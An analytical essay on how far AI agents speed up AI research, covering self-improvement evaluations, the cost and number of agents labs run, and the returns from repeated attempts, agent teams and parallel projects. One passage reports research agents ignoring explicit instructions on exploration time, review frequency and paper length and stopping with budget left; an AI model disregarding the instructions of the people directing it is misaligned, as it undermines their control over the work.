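Agents do best at research when someone can say in advance what counts as success and a program can measure it. Such tests make up most of OpenAI's assessment of whether a model can improve AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the document in which the company describes the capabilities and risks of its two latest models, has a section on what it calls AI self-improvement. As thezvi relays them, the tests ask a model to do the following:

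- find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs
- write a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output
- cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy
- improve an already-trained model at a particular task, with limited time and compute
- build a model that makes good predictions on data it has not seen

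The third of these, NanoGPT, produced what thezvi considers a huge jump. He takes it as a sign of how quickly AI goes from being of little help to very helpful once it is good enough at a task. This fits how delegation works, since an agent saves almost no work until it succeeds often enough to make up for the work of supervising it.

Anthropic similarly tests how much its models can speed up code that trains a small language model. These tests are useful because speeding up training code is real research work and speed is easy to measure. But a tenfold speed-up in such a test would not translate into a tenfold speed-up in training a frontier model. Skilled engineers have already spent years improving the code that a lab uses for its largest runs, so there are fewer improvements left to find. Some changes that help a small model also stop working at a larger scale, and finding out which ones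 takes experiments that use far more compute than the test.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first publicly released model to get that rating. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines these ratings. In the April 2025 version, a model is High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

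A High rating therefore means that the model is a strong assistant, not that it can improve itself without people. In OpenAI's poll, which used almost the same comparison as the definition, all but one of the researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer. If the answers are accurate, they directly support the rating. They don't show how much such an assistant speeds up research, because an extra engineer for every researcher may add a lot or very little, depending on whether engineering is the bottleneck.

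### Judgement about what to try

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so an agent that fails most tasks longer than four hours could still meet it. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, said in The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

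An intern usually gets a well-defined problem from someone else. Researchers at OpenAI still believe they are better than the models at finding such problems. In interviews for the November report, they also rated themselves better at knowing which directions are promising and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some said agents lack "research taste". TechRadar also lists planning experiments as a weakness.

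These researchers gave all the credit for GPT-6 Astra to people, which is consistent with that, but this is changing. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one pre-training researcher credited Codex with key insights that emerged while they were working together, according to Infobae. This is a larger contribution than Codex made to the colleague's idea, which worked only after Codex suggested a modification. A pre-training researcher who still felt better than the models at spotting good ideas had no confidence that this would last long.

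This kind of attribution measures where ideas came from, but research capacity depends more on how long it takes to find a good one. If Codex helps a researcher discard nine bad ideas in an afternoon and the researcher comes up with the tenth, a survey of central ideas would give Codex no credit. The survey could also give a model too much credit, because a model can easily produce a hundred suggestions and leave the researcher the harder task of recognising the one good one.

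A cleaner test gives agents a research question and lets them decide everything else. Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton ran such a test in the experiment where the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. They call their method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on a question that people have just answered but not yet published. The agent cannot have seen the answer in training and cannot look it up, and the researchers who review its paper have spent months on the same problem.

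The core team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. AI as Normal Technology reports that the agents did not lack ideas, and that some of the directions they abandoned impressed the reviewers. The agents could also read AI reviews of their drafts, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first day.

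The result suggests that agents are weaker at using evidence than at generating hypotheses or writing code. After getting a negative result from bad data, these agents did not look for better data, as a researcher would. More running time would not have helped, since they stopped with hours left even though they could see their budget and were encouraged to use it.

The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be, and these were not failures of judgement. Better software around the model might fix them without a better model, for example by refusing to accept a final draft before a set time. It is harder to see how software could make an agent recognise that it has abandoned its best idea for a bad reason.

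The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Brown's preference for GPT-5.6 over an intern is compatible with the rejection of research by a closely related model, because the same generation of models could be more useful than an intern on tasks someone else had specified and nearly useless as independent researchers. AI as Normal Technology points out that most evaluations of AI research test work that is easy to verify, where agents have made clear progress. A forecast of q based only on such evaluations would be too high for any lab where choosing the question is a large part of the job.

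Both models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and two papers cannot show how fast judgement is improving. Repeating the same kind of test with each new model would be more informative than asking researchers where their ideas came from. But every round would need unpublished studies and experts willing to review the results.

### One better agent or several more

A lab with a fixed budget can often choose between running a few agents on its best model and running many on a cheaper one. In the formula for effective agent labour, γ determines how many extra agents a better model is worth. Cunningham and colleagues infer a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, which makes a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index equivalent to running 16 to 35 percent more agents on the old model.

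The difference between 16 and 35 percent compounds quickly. At OpenAI's reported pace of 16.4 points a year, an agent running on this year's model would be worth about 12 agents running on last year's at the low end and about 137 at the high end, which is too wide a range to plan with. The estimate also rests on a study from 2023, when no model could reliably complete the hours-long tasks that labs now give to agents, and the same exchange rate may not apply to those tasks.

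OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test by Cognition, at about a fifth of the cost. For that kind of work, a lab could run five Sol agents for the price of one Astra agent. By the formula, Astra would have to be 5 to 11 points ahead on the capabilities index, depending on γ, to be worth five copies of Sol. Thezvi notes that the gap between them on OpenAI's version of the index is very small.

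The formula implies that a lab should do its research with Sol, and many OpenAI employees do use it as their default model for technical work. But only Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement, and thezvi points to substantial differences between the two on other tests. A general index can hide differences in the abilities that matter for research. A lab should probably give Sol the tasks that both models can do and keep Astra for the ones Sol fails at, as one would expect if capability raises s as well as q.

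Another estimate by Cunningham and colleagues can serve as a check on γ. From the uplift that AI engineers report, they calculate that each additional point on the index has raised overall research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. This figure should be smaller than 16 to 35 percent, because a better model improves only the work that agents do. In the additive model, a 9 percent gain would require agents to supply between a quarter and just over half of all useful work.

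That is hard to believe for most of the period. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than its researchers worked. With a q of 0.1, they would have supplied less than a tenth of the useful work, and a point on the index would have added 3 percent at most. So either agents were worth much more than 0.1, or γ is higher than the old study suggests, or engineers overestimate how much AI helps them. The rising number of agents may also be part of the explanation, since it would make the effect of capability look larger than it was. We can't tell which explanation is right without measuring q directly.

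Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates what further progress would bring once AI systems match the best human researchers. It measures progress in effective compute, the increase in training scale that would produce the same improvement without better algorithms. The paper's guess is that a tenfold increase would give a lab three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast, and would improve each copy's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20. A system comparable to the 1,000th-best software engineer would then become comparable to the 50th-best.

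Copies and speed together account for 3.75 times as much labour. The value of the change in rank depends on how unequal researchers are. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, believes that the best research scientists at an AI company use compute far better than the median one does. If so, an improvement in quality could matter more than any plausible increase in numbers, because one well-chosen experiment can replace many bad ones. The author calls the whole exercise speculative, and its evidence is indirect. For example, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Exams are a poor substitute for research because the questions are already written.

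Even on these assumptions, Redwood Research expects labs to keep large numbers of weaker, cheaper and faster models at work alongside their best ones, because some research work gains a lot from running in parallel and little from greater intelligence.

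## How many agents a lab can run

The number of agents working in a lab depends on how many chips the lab gives them and how much computing each agent uses. It also depends on people, because someone has to give the agents work and check the results.

### From chips to agents

Language models read and write text in tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. An agent uses tokens whenever it reads a file, reasons about a problem or writes code. Four quantities then determine how much agent labour a lab gets:

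- G, the number of chips the lab sets aside for research agents
- r, the number of tokens each chip can process in an hour
- u, the number of tokens an agent uses in an hour
- d, the number of hours a day that the agents run

The lab can run Gr/u agents at once, and in a day they log

K = (Gr / u) × (d / 8)

agent-workdays. As an invented example, suppose the lab has 1,000 chips that each process 3.6 million tokens an hour, and an agent uses 720,000 tokens an hour. The lab can run 5,000 agents at once. They log 5,000 agent-workdays if they run for eight hours and 15,000 if they run around the clock. Doubling the chips has the same effect as doubling the tokens each chip processes or halving the tokens each agent uses.

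The value of u depends heavily on the task. An agent that checks a training run every ten minutes may use few tokens between checks, whereas one rewriting a large program uses them constantly. If waiting counts as running time, the same chips can support many more monitoring agents than coding agents. Monitoring was among the kinds of work that grew notably at OpenAI between January and August 2026, so part of the growth in running time may have needed few extra chips.

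Chips can also stand idle because nobody has work ready for the agents. TBPN Digest's *openai ships gpt 5 codex model as coding agent usage grows* (2025) reports that Alexander Embiricos, who works on Codex, said in September 2025 that coding agents were limited by how people prompt them and, increasingly, by code review. A researcher can keep more agents busy as they become more capable, because each one needs new instructions less often. If a researcher does nothing but write instructions and spends ten minutes on each set, they can keep three agents going when each needs a new set every half hour, and 24 when each needs one every four hours. The number rises further when agents start and direct other agents.

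### What a billion dollars buys

Labs publish the prices they charge for tokens but say little about how they divide their chips, so it is often easier to work with money. For a budget B and a price per token p, the number of agent-workdays is

K = B / (8up)

where 8up is the price of one agent-workday. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on research agents at $400 per agent-workday. It gets 2.5 million agent-workdays a year, or 10,000 on each of 250 working days. Since chips also work at night and at weekends, the same money could instead keep about 2,300 agents running without a break all year.

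If the price per token halves, an agent-workday costs $200 and the lab gets 20,000 per working day. If each task needs twice as many tokens, perhaps because a new model reasons for longer before it acts, the effect on running time depends on how fast the agent processes the extra tokens. The table assumes that a task initially takes an agent two hours.

| Situation | Price per agent-workday | Agent-workdays per working day | Tasks attempted per working day |
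|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $400 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Price per token halves | $200 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Tokens per task then double, and the agent uses them twice as fast | $400 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Tokens per task then double, and the agent takes twice as long | $200 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

In the last two cases, the lab attempts as many tasks as it did at the start. But if the agents take twice as long on each task, the lab can truthfully report that their running time has doubled.

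### Running time at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use agents. In the table, running time is in agent-workdays, and spending is per researcher per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

| 2026 | Running time | Median spending | 90th-percentile spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | | about $50 | |
| May | 0.5 per researcher per calendar day | | |
| June | | about $150 | |
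| Mid-August | 3.1 per human workday | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The April and June values come from a chart that Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced from OpenAI's September report. The September values come from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

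Agents' running time grew about 2.6-fold between mid-August and October. The August figure, 3.1, compares agents' running time with the time people worked. The October figure, 5.7, is an average over calendar days, as Infobae reports it, and is equivalent to about eight per working day. Comparing the two figures without converting them would give an increase of only 1.8-fold. Converting May's 0.5 in the same way gives 0.7 per working day, which fits OpenAI's statement that before June its agents ran for less time in total than its people worked.

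Jungco calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of running time for every eight hours of human work. October's 5.7 agent-workdays equal 45.6 hours a day, so the average researcher had about two agents running at any time, day and night.

The figures for how many agents researchers run at once look higher because they are daily peaks. In October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than a tenth ran at least 16, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports. OpenAI's count includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts, so a researcher whose one agent splits its job among three subagents is counted as running four.

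Running several agents at once was already common at OpenAI in June. Vaughan (2026), in *openai shift to agentic ai*, cites Codex data showing that 28.6 percent of OpenAI's workers ran five or more agents at once, while 63.9 percent of individual customers never ran more than one. The 99th-percentile worker at OpenAI logged 71 hours of agent running time a day, 88 percent more than in early April. Four months later, the average researcher logged nearly two thirds of that. The comparison is loose because the June figures also cover staff outside research.

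In all these averages, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The average for people who run experiments every day could be quite different. OpenAI also says its data cover most, but not all, agent use.

### How fast spending has grown

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson of Epoch AI fitted a trend to the value of the agents' work at list prices. A doubling time of roughly a month matches the table, in which median spending rises 48-fold in the six months from April to October.

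Part of this growth reflects a low starting point. In January, the median researcher used agents only modestly. By June, the median member of the research department generated 56 times as many tokens as in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* gives a 124-fold rise since December for the typical research employee. These multiples are better evidence of how little people used agents in late 2025 than of how many agents OpenAI now runs.

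Spending can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model. Median spending roughly quadrupled between June and late August, with a sharp jump in late July. Willison's best guess is that researchers had gained access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the jump reflects a higher price per agent rather than more agents.

Monthly doubling cannot last long. Another year of it would raise the median researcher's token use from $2,400 a day to almost $10 million. OpenAI would run out of chips long before then, unless token prices fell nearly as fast as use grew.

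### What an agent-workday costs

The same figures allow a rough check on the assumed price of $400. Because 5.7 is an average, it should be compared with average spending, which a minority of very heavy users pulls far above October's median of $2,400. A tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day, and another 40 percent used at least $2,400, so the average was at least $3,260 even if everyone else used nothing. Dividing that by 5.7 makes an agent-workday worth at least $570, or at least about $410 if OpenAI averages spending over working days only.

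The true price is probably well above the minimum. If spending is log-normally distributed, a common pattern when a few values are very large, the average is about $11,000 a day. An agent-workday would then cost between $1,400 and $2,000, depending on which days OpenAI counts. The shape of the distribution is a guess based on two points, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

An experiment at Anthropic gives a much lower price of about $180 per agent-workday. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in April 2026 the company described a test in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute. That bill may cover the agents' experiments as well as the agents themselves. The two companies use different models for different work, so the two prices don't conflict. A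 budget of $1 billion a year would pay for about 22,000 agents each working day at $180 but only 2,000 at $2,000.

The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's figures use its published prices, not what it pays to run the agents. The published price is still a reasonable measure of the cost if customers are waiting for the same chips, because OpenAI gives up their revenue when it runs its own agents instead. If the chips would otherwise be idle, as some may be at night, running an agent costs little more than the electricity.

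The price also determines how useful an agent must be to be worth running. If an agent-workday costs $400 and replaces a tenth of a human workday (q = 0.1), the lab pays $4,000 for each human workday it replaces, or $1 million for a working year. At $2,000 per agent-workday, the same year of work costs $5 million. Few labs would pay that much for routine engineering. Heavy use at such prices suggests that q is well above 0.1 for the most expensive work, that the real cost is far below list price, or that researchers use agents too freely because they don't pay for them. The third explanation is plausible, because OpenAI's heaviest users doubled their spending in one month.

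### What raises and lowers the number

More chips raise the number of agents directly, but they cannot explain most of the recent growth at OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimate that the company's compute spending triples every year implies growth of about 1.6-fold over five months. Running time per researcher rose elevenfold in the five months to October. The remaining factor of about seven must come from giving research agents a larger share of the chips, getting more tokens out of each chip, or using fewer tokens per hour of running time. (Better chips also give more computing per dollar, but not seven times more in five months.)

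Agents probably did not become much more economical. Median spending rose faster than average running time over roughly the same period, which suggests that an hour of running time became more expensive at list prices. The comparison is imperfect, because the median also rises when occasional users start using agents every day. Still, OpenAI most likely gave research agents a much larger share of its chips. A lab can do that only for a while, since a share of 5 percent can grow sevenfold but a share of 20 percent would pass 100 percent. Once the share stops rising, growth in the number of agents is limited by how fast the lab adds chips and how fast agents become more efficient at using them.

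Better serving software, such as the changes behind OpenAI's 20 percent cut in serving costs, raises the number of tokens each chip processes. Making a model respond faster is a different kind of improvement. A chip usually processes the most tokens in total when it serves many agents at once, but each agent then waits longer for its next token, so a lab that wants quick answers has to put fewer agents on each chip. Running fewer agents may lose the lab little useful work, because each one gets more done in an hour.

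Longer reasoning and larger models reduce the number of agents a lab can run. If a model uses twice as many tokens per hour, the same chips can support half as many copies. A larger model needs more computation per token, so each chip processes fewer tokens per hour.

Monitoring also uses inference compute, because labs have other models read what the agents do. According to the Ukrainian-language report *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, monitoring at OpenAI can use about 20 percent as much inference compute as the agents being monitored. At that rate, a lab with enough chips to run 12 unmonitored agents can run only 10 monitored ones. Monitoring compute grows with the number of agents, so buying more chips doesn't reduce its share of the total.

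A lab's own agents compete with paying customers for chips. TBPN Digest reports that demand was so heavy when OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a model for coding agents, in September 2025 that the company spent the morning searching for more chips. It slowed the model down to spread the load across users rather than cut anyone off. A lab in that position could also take chips from its own agents. Good models attract customers, so this pressure may be strongest when the lab has a new model that its researchers want to use.

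The effects can largely cancel out. The next table applies some of them to the lab that gets 10,000 agent-workdays per working day. The sizes are invented, except for the serving and monitoring figures and the growth in chips, which uses Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's spending.

| Change | Factor | Agent-workdays per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as many chips | 3 | 30,000 |
| Serving costs fall by 20 percent | 1.25 | 12,500 |
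| Agents use twice as many tokens per hour | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Monitoring adds 20 percent to inference compute | 0.83 | 8,300 |
| Customers take a quarter of the agents' chips | 0.75 | 7,500 |
| All five together | 1.17 | 11,700 |

The lab has three times as many chips as before but only 17 percent more agent labour, measured by running time. It may still get much more research done if the agents use the extra tokens well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if capability and inference compute are strong complements, slow growth in inference compute could become a bottleneck and weaken the effect of better models on research.

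### Cheaper tokens and cheaper tasks

Falling token prices do not necessarily make research tasks cheaper, because a newer model may use more tokens to complete the same task. GPT-5-Codex used roughly 90 percent fewer tokens than standard GPT-5 on easy requests but about twice as many on hard ones. Suppose a researcher makes nine easy requests that used to take 1,000 tokens each and one hard request that used to take 100,000. The total rises from 109,000 tokens to about 201,000, although nine of the ten requests use far fewer tokens. The price per token would have to fall by 46 percent to keep the bill the same. Research agents get many hard requests, so an average over all customers can be a poor guide to what a lab pays for research.

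The opposite can also happen, because an agent that fails less often wastes fewer tokens on failed attempts. If each attempt at a two-to-four-hour task costs $100, a success costs $435 at OpenAI's March success rate of 23 percent and $217 at its October rate of 46 percent, with no change in the price per token. If the newer agents also use twice as many tokens per attempt, a success costs $435 again. The direction of the overall trend depends on how success rates and token use change together, but OpenAI reports spending and success separately in its headline figures.

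Even the price per success leaves out the cost of people's time. Suppose a researcher costs the lab $4,000 a day, or $500 an hour, and briefing the agent and checking its work still take half an hour per attempt. Each attempt then costs $250 in human time plus $100 for the agent, so at the 46 percent success rate, each success costs $761. Halving token prices lowers this to $652. Raising the success rate to 60 percent without changing token prices lowers it to $583.

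## What additional agents contribute

A lab can use additional agents to attempt the same task several times and keep the best result, to divide a task into parts, or to start more projects. OpenAI's counts of running agents don't distinguish between these uses. A researcher's sixteen agents may each be separately trying to fix the same bug or running unrelated experiments, and these are likely to add very different amounts to research output.

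### Repeated attempts at one task

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. If attempts are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success (p = 0.1), ten attempts (k = 10) raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. Twenty attempts raise it to 88 percent, and reaching 99 percent takes 44 attempts.

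Real gains are usually smaller, because tasks differ in difficulty and copies of one model tend to fail at the same ones. Suppose that for half of a lab's tasks, an agent succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, and for the other half it never succeeds. Its average success rate is still 10 percent, but ten attempts at every task solve only 45 percent of the tasks, and no number of attempts can solve more than 50 percent.

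*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, made up to 250 attempts to fix each of the real software problems in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The table compares the results with what the formula predicts if every problem is equally hard.

| Attempts per problem | Predicted share solved | Measured share solved |
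|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 58% | 29.6% |
| 250 | almost 100% | 56% |

The measured gains are still large. Five attempts by this cheap model solved more problems than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost. But repeated attempts help only if the model already has some ability. On programming contest problems, the share solved by Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000, while every model in the Pythia family stayed at zero.

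All of these models are long out of date, but more recent agents also gain from repeated attempts, at least when they are small. In *MolmoWeb* (2026), two web-browsing agents gained more than 20 percentage points when they had four attempts at a task instead of one.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain why extra copies add less than the formula predicts. The paper tests small models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. When a model answers the same question several times, each answer contains the model's typical error on that question plus a random error that is practically uncorrelated between answers. Averaging more answers removes the random error but not the typical one.

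Different models tend to make similar errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. In the same paper, the typical errors of two models have an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme values. Models from the same family are not noticeably more alike than others. On three sets of questions, pooling 14 or 15 models barely reduced the shared error, but if the errors had been independent, they would have shrunk almost fourfold. These results come from short questions and small models, so frontier agents on long tasks may behave differently. Better models may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

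A person or program also has to recognise the right answer. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct mathematics problems without an automatic checker. When the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. The share for which the usual selection methods picked a correct answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, so almost all the benefit of the extra attempts was lost.

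Taking a vote doesn't help if models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of legal questions. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3 percent, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. Agents are also unreliable judges of their own work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways for agents to choose among their attempts, and all fall short of a perfect judge. GPT-5 sometimes rejected a correct attempt even when it had only one to assess.

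An extra agent can improve how a final answer is produced from several attempts. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) use an agent that searches the full records of the attempts and writes a combined answer. This method beat existing ways of combining attempts by up to 5.3 percentage points on average. It costs at most as much as one more attempt, so it adds no more than a tenth to the cost of ten attempts.

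If a researcher has to check the results, repeated attempts can soon take more time than they save. At half an hour per result, checking ten attempts takes up to five hours, even if the researcher could have done the task by hand in three. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful for work with an automatic test, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. They are much less useful for choosing a research direction, because a lab may need months to find out whether the choice was right.

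### Dividing one task among several agents

Dividing a task avoids some of this repetition, but the agents have to exchange information and fit their results together. The most systematic study so far, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations. In one kind of team, agents worked independently and a separate step merged their results without checking them. The other three used a central coordinator, debate between equal agents, or both. All systems had the same tools, instructions and total computation, so each member of a team had less computation than an agent working alone.

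The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change from that rate for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Kind of work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software problems | 52% | −2% | −15% |
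| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average over all teams and benchmarks was a loss of 0.3 percent, but this is not very informative because the results vary so much. Financial analysis divides easily because one agent can read a company's filings while another looks for news about it. Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step changes what the next one should be. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. Teams with a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see it.

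Teams are also less efficient. A single agent took about 7 reasoning turns per task, teams with a coordinator took 28, and hybrid teams took 44. Single agents had about three times as many successes per token as coordinated teams and five times as many as hybrid teams. These ratios are rough, because the paper also states that every system used the same total number of reasoning tokens.

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 percent of the tasks. OpenAI's agents would be at that threshold on tasks of two to four hours, which they complete alone 46 percent of the time. The threshold fits 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but it is uncertain because the statistical term behind it is no longer significant once the analysis allows for the small number of benchmarks. Adding agents also doesn't always help when the success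 rate is below 45 percent. Single agents did equally badly on financial analysis and command-line tasks, but teams did much better only on financial analysis.

Teams of agents look better if a lab can increase its computing budget. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans a search and sends out several subagents at once. On the company's internal test, this system did 90.2 percent better than a single agent. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system answered it by splitting the companies between subagents, whereas the single agent searched through them slowly and failed.

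In Anthropic's data, single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams use about fifteen times as many. If those averages apply to the internal test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent and performed not quite twice as well. Some of the gain may come from the extra tokens. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Teams also save time, which may matter more to a lab than tokens. Running subagents and their searches in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 percent. According to Anthropic, most coding tasks offered fewer opportunities to work in parallel.

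Larger teams spend more of their effort on communication. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, while with the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, coordinated teams gained little beyond five. Across the kinds of team, the number of reasoning turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a large team would more than triple its turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar limit in application development. Tokens per agent fell up to about eight agents, then rose, though this measures only token use and not the quality of the applications.

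A lab with a hundred agents can avoid some of these losses by running several small teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested this on 12 long tasks that a program could score, including writing fast code for AI chips and proving theorems. Ten teams of ten beat 100 agents working separately on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the paper compared them.

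Dividing 100 agents into ten teams can produce a better top result than running them separately or as one large team. Suppose a single agent scores 50 on average, a team of ten scores 65 and a team of a hundred scores 70, each with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 single agents scores about 75, because a few of so many attempts are very lucky. The best of ten teams scores about 80. The large team has the highest average but gets only one attempt, so its expected score is 70. Dividing the agents helps only if the lab can identify the best result, so it depends on an automatic test, just as repeated attempts do.

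### More projects at once

Agents on unrelated projects do not need to communicate, and a failure in one project need not affect the others. This use of agents should therefore come closest to the additive model, in which twice as many agents do twice as much work. There is little direct evidence on how well it works, although it may be the most important use for a lab with more ideas than staff.

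One limit on what additional agents contribute is the number of projects worth doing. A lab that chooses well starts with its best ideas, so each further project is worth a little less. If every project is worth 2 percent less than the one before it, the first 50 are worth 32 times as much as the best one in total, and the next 50 add only another 12. Going from 50 projects to 100 then raises their total value by 36 percent, even if no agent repeats another's work.

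Projects also need people who understand all the results well enough to decide what to do next. Even if one researcher can keep 24 agents supplied with instructions, 24 unrelated projects are harder to keep in mind than 24 parts of one project.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the use of AI to solve the many open problems left by Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about fifty, but some six hundred were left, and people were still "chipping away at one or two" of those. Tao expected the next big advance in models to help solve a few more. Until then, more runs of the same model would mostly have returned to problems it had already failed to solve.

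### When the easy improvements run out

Cunningham and Shetty turn this pattern into a simple model. The possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, though slowly. Agents pick faster but can only reach the low ones. If φ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share still on the tree is

φ · e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − φ) · e^(−r_H x_H)

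Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can pick. (Cunningham and Shetty write φ as λ, but it has nothing to do with parallel returns.)

Suppose agents can reach 30 percent of the apples and find those ten times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1). The table shows the share of apples picked if a lab spends its whole budget on either agents or people.

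| Units of spending | Agents only | People only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 29% | 26% |
| 4 | 29% | 33% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |

The first unit spent on agents picks as many apples as two units spent on people. The second unit spent on agents adds only 7 percentage points, and the third less than 3. The best plan is to spend the first 1.35 units or so on agents and the rest on people. Agents leave fewer apples on the tree but don't help people find the remaining ones faster. In this model, a new generation of agents therefore gives research a one-time gain but doesn't permanently speed up progress.

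Under ordinary crowding, with a constant exponent λ, doubling the number of agents always adds something, but here their contribution has a ceiling that only more capable agents can raise. In practice the steps may blend into steady progress, since labs release new models often and each human discovery can put further discoveries within the agents' reach. The model also leaves out the help that agents give to people, which may be worth more than what agents find on their own.

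METR, where both authors work, has since proposed a measure based on this idea. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. In the table it is about 3.4 units. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR's first test, in July 2026, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible. Since 2024, contestants have cut the time on eight chips from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that a further 1 percent improvement would take roughly 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then gave agents running on six models up to $10,000 each and up to five days, and retested any improvements they claimed.

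The agents on Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 achieved nothing that survived retesting. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 percent. At METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would have brought 4 percent. The expenditure horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
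| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

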